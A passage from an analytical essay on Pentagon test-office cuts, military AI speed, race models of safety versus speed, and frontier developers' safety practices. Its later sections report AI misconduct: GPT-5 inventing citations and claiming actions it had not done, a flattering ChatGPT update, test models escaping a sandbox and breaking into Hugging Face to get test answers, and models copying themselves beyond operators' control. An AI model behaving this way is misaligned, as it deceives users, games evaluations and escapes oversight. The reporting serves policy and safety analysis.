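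Removing reviewers doesn't necessarily speed up reviews, because the law still requires DOT&E to approve the test plans of major programmes. GAO's breakdown by division shows about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and just under four by January 2026. If reviewers had been busy 45 percent of the time before the cut, then in the simple queue model used earlier, the average wait for a two-week review would have risen from under two weeks to about 13, then fallen to about three as posts returned. The office could avoid such a queue by reading each plan less carefully. GAO found that staff had more work than they could handle, but it did not report whether approvals became slower or faster.

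Speed may not have been the only motive for the cuts. Several unnamed sources told Albon that senior leaders were frustrated by DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defence project. They also described long-standing tension between DOT&E and the armed services. These accounts are hard to check because the sources are anonymous, and Hegseth's memo does not mention Golden Dome.

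The Pentagon could have addressed slow testing more directly by involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds, the methods most likely to save time without missing faults. In December 2025, GAO found that the test policies covering most weapons spending largely lacked such practices. According to the letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

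### Orders to clear the way for AI

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 focuses on approvals. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in security authorisation, testing, certification and contracting, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month, he said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

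The strategy calls slowness riskier than "imperfect alignment" and orders the Pentagon's AI office to report every month on how quickly its priority projects deploy AI. The office must also measure how much people use each system and what the system contributes to missions, and future funding depends mainly on those two measures. The public memo does not order anyone to count failures, repairs or withdrawals. Project leaders therefore have a stronger reason to deliver early than to look for rare faults, since a dangerous system can be heavily used until it fails, as the Patriot was.

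The strictest deadline is for commercial AI models. The Department of War wants the latest ones available to its forces within 30 days of public release, which would help keep slow approvals from leaving units with outdated models. If a developer releases a model every two months and the Pentagon takes the full 30 days to approve each one, the newest model available to units will always be between one and three months old.

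All testing and security review must then fit into those 30 days. A month may be plenty for a program that summarises documents, particularly if testers can rerun automated checks from the previous version, but it is short for a model that helps choose targets. In the illustrative test programme described earlier, testers found half as many serious faults in the first month as in all six months.

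The strategy keeps some testing. One of its seven priority projects is meant to improve simulation, and another pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Hegseth wants developers to get feedback from users "within days not years". Ukraine uses a similar method, but it would find faults more slowly in peacetime.

In his speech, Hegseth also narrowed the Pentagon's definition of responsible AI to "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. He ordered contracts to allow "any lawful use", a condition that later contributed to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Removing a supplier's restrictions can make more uses available sooner, but it doesn't make the software more accurate.

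The same AI office had already stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research chief. Some analysts warned that this could create "new bureaucratic barriers" to fielding AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. But Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had given it a chance "to move much more quickly". He did not compare delivery times before and after the change.

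### The directive on autonomous weapons

The rules for autonomous weapons have changed less than the strategy might suggest. President Trump's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, which sets those rules, passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

People disagree about how much needs rewriting. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Clearer definitions could save time because a programme manager could see early whether a weapon needs the senior review. Shortening the tests, by contrast, would give engineers less time to find the same faults.

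Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the senior review, describing the weapon and giving its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The requirement doesn't delay an urgent weapon, since the notice can follow the waiver, but it gives legislators a record to compare with the weapon's later performance.

### What GAO found, and what it did not

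For GAO's June 2026 report on the test office, officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that the loss of staff and expertise had increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO's published findings do not identify a weapon in which this had happened, but the report is sometimes quoted as if it had. The summary of Scanlon (2026), *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, for example, reads: "Workforce reductions meant that weapon systems reach warfighters with 'undocumented shortfalls'".

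The officials are well placed to judge, though they have an interest in getting their colleagues back. Some of their other complaints are easier to verify. They lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Some officials had to assess weapons in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reports a gap in electronic warfare, where Russian jamming had already exposed weaknesses in American drones.

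The word "undocumented" in GAO's finding matters because commanders can work around a weakness they know about, as they did with the Predator over Afghanistan. A DOT&E test report doesn't remove a weapon's faults, but without one, crews have to discover them themselves.

Testers also told GAO they worry that the armed services could use the Pentagon's faster route for new weapons to avoid some operational and live-ammunition tests. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand such oversight. The services may have tested the others themselves, but without DOT&E's independent oversight.

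GAO's second report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examines the Responsible AI Division, the part of the Pentagon that was supposed to make safety work speed up AI adoption. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI was based on the idea that trust reduces hesitation and so leads to faster adoption. The division's job was to build that trust through testing and monitoring while also simplifying rules.

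The division never had many people to do this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each filled post. The armed services and agencies carry out most of the work themselves, so the division does not have to check each use, but it is supposed to provide guidance and tools for all of them.

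Not all of this resulted from the 2025 and 2026 changes. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of GAO's report, notes that the council coordinating the work stopped meeting in late 2024, before the present leadership took office, and started again in August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had problems during the gap that a working council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting other organisations' methods while setting up its own oversight. This is modest evidence that neglecting safety work can waste time, though GAO did not measure how much.

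According to the summary, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026, four years after it appeared. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the current reorganisation.

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four said no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten examples can't represent all 378, but they suggest that the Pentagon had not yet applied its responsible-AI programme widely enough for anyone to tell whether it speeds up or slows down adoption.

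### LUCAS and Maven

Hegseth's cut to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, probably did not speed up LUCAS, the cheap attack drone that flew in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract in summer 2025. Supporters of the changes can point to the timing, since the cut came a few weeks or months before the contract. But Albon notes that the law requires DOT&E to approve test plans for programmes with development costs above $525 million, in 2020 dollars, or expected purchases above $3 billion, and LUCAS's contract was worth $30 million. The office can also oversee smaller programmes, but a cheap copy of a proven Iranian drone would be an odd choice.

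LUCAS also reached combat before the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09. The January strategy could have helped in the last few months, for example by hurrying a security approval, but there is no public evidence that it removed any particular step. The copied design, the low price and strong demand from commanders explain the speed at least as well as the strategy does.

Years before the cuts, the Pentagon could already field a few badly wanted systems quickly, as it did with the Gray Eagle and the armed Predator. To show that the cuts made a difference, it would have to field many ordinary systems quickly too.

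Maven, the targeting software that American staff used heavily in the war with Iran, is an even weaker example of what the changes achieved. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in images and video, so it had been developed and used for more than seven years before the test office lost its staff. Maven reportedly raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and later to 5,000. Newer models may account for part of that increase, and faster approval may have brought them in sooner, but most of the groundwork was done under earlier administrations.

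A rise in the number of targets does not show how many were correct. Suppose 200 people each spend 12 hours a day checking targets. They can put 24 hours of work into each target if there are 100 a day, 2.4 hours if there are 1,000, and about 29 minutes if there are 5,000. If 1 percent of the targets are wrong before anyone checks them, the number of mistakes to catch each day rises from one at 100 targets to 50 at 5,000. An error rate that was tolerable at the old pace may not be at the new one, so faster targeting increases the need for testing even if the software has not changed.

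During the war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff used Maven heavily in the war, but that does not show that Maven selected the school. Software could have misidentified the building, an analyst could have relied on an old database entry, or a weapon aimed at something nearby could have missed. Better testing of image recognition would help only with the first of these, and more time for checking might help with the second. Without a record of how the school came to be hit, nobody can fairly attribute the deaths to AI, and there is even less basis for attributing them to the loss of staff at an office that mainly evaluates large weapons.

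GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models, is a better example of rapid delivery. Hegseth announced it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and a month later he said xAI's Grok would be added within weeks. Under the strategy, it is meant for three million people. But it needed no new hardware in the field, and most mistakes in office work do less damage than a mistake with a weapon. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the Pentagon approved targeting software the same way.

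### Early results favour the cuts

Benefits from skipping a test appear at once, while the costs can take years. The costly system from the earlier arithmetic makes this easy to see. Half of such systems have a serious fault that takes 24 months to repair in service. A six-month test catches most of these faults, and engineers can then repair them in three months. Suppose 100 systems of this kind are ready on the same day:

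| Months later | Working systems, no test | Working systems, six-month test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 50 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 90 |
| 31 | 100 | 100 |

After three months, units have all 100 untested systems and none of the tested ones, so skipping the test looks like an obvious success, especially to someone who counts deliveries. After a year, the tested group is far ahead. A fair judgement therefore needs at least a year or two of results for each system and a count of the ones that work.

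By the end of November 2026, 18 months had passed since the cut to the test office, a short time for weapons that take 12 years to develop. Those that reached units in 2026 had mostly gone through design and early testing under the old arrangements, so a good record for them would partly reflect safety work that the Pentagon has since reduced. Faults in weapons now being designed may not appear until the 2030s. Faults as rare as the Patriot's could take longer, and a peacetime unit might never see them.

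The results have also become harder for the public to follow. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported their demand for an explanation in August. The Pentagon again defended its cuts to the office as a way to save money, which is a reason to have fewer staff but hardly explains removing existing reports.

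DOT&E recorded in those annual reports, for instance, that commanders had refused to use an unreliable targeting pod over Afghanistan. The law requires the office to send Congress an unclassified version of its report, so legislators may still learn of similar cases, but outside researchers may not. Fewer published failures after 2026 could simply mean that the Pentagon publishes less.

The Pentagon could make a better comparison by tracking the 15 fast-route efforts that DOT&E oversees and the 95 or so that it does not. For each, it could record when the system reached a unit, how long repairs took and whether the unit was still using it two years later. DOT&E probably chose to oversee the larger and riskier efforts, so analysts would need to compare similar systems. They would also need dates and repair records for the efforts that no independent tester now monitors.

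## Race models and the assumption that safety costs speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", Lawfare reports. Economists and political scientists have modelled such races mathematically, both between states and between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their models usually predict that competitors will cut safety work for fear that a rival will finish first. But most of them assume that safety work slows down whoever does it, and the military record only partly supports that assumption.

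### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

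c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Taking every precaution always lowers a team's score by one point, so when µ is 0.5, even the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping its precautions. When µ is 10, skipping precautions seldom decides the race.

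Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and now runs a greater risk of disaster when it does. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, five teams choose 0.4 and two teams choose total safety.

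Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team just behind it. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 points more capable can afford a safety level of 0.3. At any higher level, the runner-up could profitably undercut it. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones take small risks. These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 2:

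| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race nearly always makes it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because having more teams then makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.

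Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and steering research towards approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage. Faster test methods would also raise the level of safety that teams choose. If total safety set a team back by half a point instead of one, the five teams that chose a safety level of 0.2 would choose 0.4.

We can't use the model to find out whether safety work slows teams down, because it assumes so by subtracting safety from each team's score. It also leaves out the main way testing saved time in weapons programmes, which was by avoiding long repairs later. In the model, a careless winner either succeeds or causes a disaster for everyone, so no team can finish first with a faulty product, spend two years repairing it and be overtaken.

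Later models often make the same assumption. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams spend more and move more slowly. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races gives up some safety to move faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more careful, stating only that rivals will cut alignment work to the minimum if it slows the growth of capability.

### How much a small lead is worth

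The more capable side doesn't always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the subtraction but added luck. In their race between two states, a state whose score is d points higher wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of victory. Openness about capabilities is also less harmful than Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest. In one of the examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give, it is riskier than secrecy only when m is above about 6.

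By this reasoning, states should feel less pressure to cut corners on drones than on a technology they expect to settle a rivalry for good. Russia's head start in fibre-optic drones was valuable, but it did not decide the war, and Ukraine had time to copy them.

### When a safer technology is used sooner

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state learns over time, and in every period it can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states, but a state that completely masters the technology can use it without risk.

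Safety research can make this race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead and a full deployment carries a 21 percent risk of disaster. That risk makes both states wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The overall risk is about 4 percent. If researchers cut the risk of a full deployment to 16 percent, both states deploy their most capable version at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17 percent.

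Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Here safety work does speed up fielding, but the result is harmful. Stafford and colleagues apply the point to fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety could persuade governments to field them while serious risks remain. But when enmity between states is high, they may already be using their riskiest technology, in which case making it safer reduces the danger.

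The example probably overstates how often safety research backfires. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Emery-Xu, Stafford and others, in which competitors usually offset some or all of a safety improvement by pushing for more performance. Total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety improvements help most when developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, because they have little room to take on more risk.

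*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how safety progress can encourage restraint. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the hazard is low, keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high, and may do either in between. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but does not guarantee it, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up loses less time. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

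The two results differ partly because safety research makes a risky deployment more tempting in Stafford and colleagues' example, whereas it reduces the loss from waiting in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A quicker test for military AI could do both, since a state would lose less time by testing and might also become confident enough to field a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

### Dividing a fixed budget

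In two other models from 2026, safety and speed draw on the same resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm a limited amount of resources to divide between the two. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, so it may as well try to win. But a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too.

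Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. These are results for one scenario and not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's worked example.

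More safety work alone reduces the risk much less in this model. If every developer had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would still be 53.6 percent. Gan also finds that auditing safety without limiting speed does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster.

Computing power used for safety research cannot be used for anything else, so a fixed budget is a reasonable assumption there. It is less reasonable for a test that spares the developer a long repair, because the test may save more engineering time than it takes.

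### What a safety tax measures

A safety tax is the time, money or performance that safety work costs a developer, net of what it gives back. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the term in a model where developers split their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which makes them competitive. If P(s) is a developer's speed at safety level s, its tax is

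P(0) − P(s)

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the tax is s. The tax could also be zero, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls the "No Tax" case, or negative if safety work makes the developer faster.

Some definitions rule out a negative tax. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, represents safety and capability as directions inside an AI model and defines the tax rate as the squared overlap between them. The rate is 0 if the safety direction is at right angles to everything that capability depends on, 0.25 at an angle of 60 degrees, and 1 with complete overlap. Because a square is never negative, this measure can't represent safety work that improves capability. It may suit a finished model whose behaviour developers adjust, but it would describe a weapons programme poorly.

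### If safety adds speed up to a point

If every increase in safety made a developer faster, total safety would be the best strategy in the race, and developers would choose less only out of ignorance. The earlier testing calculation suggests a case between this and one where safety always slowed developers down, because the first three months of the six-month test saved time and the last three lost some of it.

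As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that safety adds this much to a team's score:

0.6s − 0.5s²

| Safety level | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed gained | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The gain from safety work peaks at a safety level of 0.6. A team with total safety beats an equally capable team that takes no precautions by 0.10 points, but it loses to one that stops at 0.6 and draws with one that stops at 0.2. Its safety tax is negative overall, meaning that safety work has made it faster, but it loses 0.08 points by going from 0.6 to 1 and would be faster if it did less.

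Competition pulls teams towards the peak, but fear of disaster holds them above it. Beyond 0.6, a little more safety costs only s − 0.6 points per unit instead of a whole point. If we put that into Armstrong and colleagues' model for teams that know nobody's capability, the balance becomes

s × (s − 0.6) = µ ÷ (e × n)

With µ and e at 1, the two assumptions lead to very different races:

| Teams | Safety level if safety always costs speed | Risk of disaster | Safety level if the gain peaks at 0.6 | Risk of disaster |
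|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.84 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.74 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.62 | 38% |

So it matters a great deal whether safety work speeds up development, even if only up to a point. Under the old assumption that safety work slows development, a crowded race drives safety towards zero, whereas here it never falls below 0.6. But a winner with a safety level of 0.62 still has a 38 percent chance of causing a disaster, so safety work can speed up fielding on the whole while racing still leaves safety dangerously low.

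The shortfall is probably mostly in safety work that protects people other than the customer. A developer loses time if its drone won't start, because the customer sends it back. It may lose none if the drone occasionally mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, particularly if nobody traces the resulting attack to the software. Competition alone therefore gives the developer a much stronger reason to fix the motor than to fix the target recognition.

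Buyers and governments can move the peak by penalizing such faults. Suppose armed forces refuse systems that have not passed an independent test for mistaken identification, and the gain becomes 0.8s − 0.5s². The peak moves from 0.6 to 0.8, and in the example with five teams, every team chooses total safety. Such a rule can work even if total safety isn't the fastest choice, as long as the teams' own fear of disaster outweighs the speed they lose by going past the peak.

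Nobody has measured this curve for military AI, and the peak is likely to differ between a $400 drone and a missile-defence system.

### What the racers believe

Developers and governments decide how much safety work to do based on what they believe they lose by doing it. Suppose that five teams face the curve that peaks at 0.6 but wrongly believe that more safety always slows them down. They choose a safety level of 0.2 and gain 0.10 points. If they knew the truth, they would choose 0.84 and gain 0.15. The mistake makes them slower and raises the risk of disaster from 16 to 80 percent. As long as all five teams share the mistake, none falls behind the others, so competition won't correct it.

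Gilad Abiri thinks governments are making a mistake of this kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Hegseth's "speed wins" fits the description, though he could answer that some approvals he wants to remove find no faults and only cause delays. A developer could also make the opposite mistake of believing that all safety work saves at least as much time as it takes, and may then be surprised when a less careful rival gets ahead.

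False beliefs about a rival's progress can start a race or speed one up. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built them rapidly, and by the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

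An experiment suggests that people also react strongly to what a rival has just done. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just done so or they were falling behind.

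The findings about opponents and falling behind come from exploratory analysis, after the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. The players also risked only their own winnings. Because the unsafe move was faster in the game, the experiment can't show how people behave when cutting corners would slow them down, but it does suggest that a report of a rival's recklessness could make others reckless too.

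Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race, but that the perception of one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. On this view, the danger is a race to cut safety work, which can begin even if nobody gains by it, as long as each side believes the other is saving time by testing less.

Evidence about what happened to rushed systems could weaken the assumption that safety work slows fielding. Publishing a weapon's capabilities may intensify a close race, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, but publishing how long its faults kept it out of use shows rivals how much time they might lose by rushing too. The Pentagon published many such records in its annual test reports before it took the reports off its website.

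## What carries over to frontier AI developers

Frontier developers sell one model for many purposes, so no single weapon in the military record is a good comparison. A student who gets a bad answer from a chatbot is in much the same position as a pilot whose $400 drone won't start. An intelligence officer who uses the same model to sort possible targets may be closer to a Patriot crew. Whether early safety work saves a developer time depends on conditions that vary by use.

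### How models compare with drones and Patriots

Most chatbot failures do little harm. The serious ones come from a few uses, and *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper (Withers, Kim and Chiu, 2026), singles out two. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer change it or shut it down. A model that helps to train its successors might pass its faults on to them. A fault in a frontier model also reaches everyone who uses that version, while a bad drone design affects only the units that bought it.

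A model's mistakes are often harder to notice than a drone crash because they look like good work. In tests on conversations representative of ordinary use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes invented citations or claimed to have done things it had not, even though its written reasoning contradicted the claim. A programmer soon notices code that won't run, but an analyst may never notice an invented source in a well-written summary.

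Users report the faults they do notice faster than any army could. If a fault appears in one conversation out of a million and people hold 100 million conversations a day, about 100 people will encounter it on the first day. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but other results looked good and it released the update. A longer test might have spared users three days of flattery, but that would be a small gain for even a week's delay.

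A developer could plausibly repair a model in three days if it runs on the developer's own computers, but not if people have already downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because nobody can recall the copies. Replacing a model inside other software can also be slow. In 2026 the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems, because of a contract dispute rather than a fault.

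If a serious fault forced such a replacement, R in the earlier arithmetic would be about seven months. Suppose half of all models have such a fault, a test catches 80 percent of them, and the developer can repair one in half a month before delivery. A test then saves time if it delays delivery by less than 0.5 × 0.8 × (7 − 0.5) = 2.6 months. That limit is much longer than the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models. But seven months is probably too high for most faults, since a corrected version of the same model would need less rebuilding than a rival's model, and the Pentagon had given itself half a year.

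The harm often falls on people other than the developer's customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the damage was limited, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face described it publicly about a week later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay inside their own systems.

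The comparison with weapons partly fails here. A missile usually endangers outsiders only once a military unit has it, so delaying delivery also delays the danger. These models did their damage during the test, and one of them was a model OpenAI had not released. Delaying release would not have protected anyone, though a better-sealed test environment might have.

### What safeguards cost and what they made possible

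Moonshot, a Chinese developer, measured how much one safeguard reduced a model's capability. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model less useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the safeguard removed about a sixth of the improvement. It also made the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills to find weaknesses in their own networks.

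Despite the sacrifice, Moonshot's Kimi still led the models with downloadable weights in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had to act before release because it cannot filter requests to a copy on somebody else's computer. Someone with the right data could presumably train part of the skill back in.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up time and sales by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. It did this because the model's hacking ability had increased sharply. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The restriction therefore had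 a real basis, though outsiders can't easily tell how strict it needed to be.

Other customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. This resembles the safety system on the AI-flown F-16. Anthropic used the same arrangement in November, releasing one underlying model as Fable 5.2 for general use and as Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

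Safety work let Anthropic release Fable widely sooner, but only because the company had already ruled out releasing the model without safeguards. A developer with no such rule could have sold it to everyone in April. Customers are also worse off whenever the safeguards mistake a legitimate request for a dangerous one and the weaker model answers it.

### Shorter tests and conditional promises

Testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers of a later model, o3, were getting less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a legitimate way to shorten testing, but automated checks mostly look for faults people have already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that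 testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. The complaints came from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted more time for their own tests.

The race models predict this kind of pressure, and some developers' safety rules allow for it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

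Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, and the company loosened the policy further in February 2026. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic now promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

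Such clauses are reasonable for safety work that slows a developer down, because a careful company that stops while a reckless one continues may prevent little harm. They make no sense for tests that save more repair time than they take, since a company would lose time by dropping those tests, whatever its rivals do. The clauses also make each company's caution depend on what it believes about its competitors, and the "missile gap" showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong.

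Outsiders have trouble checking how much caution remains. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that claim in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

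METR does for an AI developer some of what the Pentagon's operational test office does for a weapons programme, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider see unflattering examples. A model's limited ability is a safeguard, but one that weakens with every new model. A developer with no better evidence of safety may eventually have to either hold a model back or release it without knowing whether it is safe, and alignment work done now could help it avoid that choice.

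### The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, was the first frontier developer to put models on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts excluded use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei objects to such surveillance on principle, even where the law allows it, as when agencies buy records of people's movements without a warrant. He objects to the weapons mostly because he thinks frontier models are not yet reliable enough, and he says the Pentagon did not accept his offer to work together on reliability.

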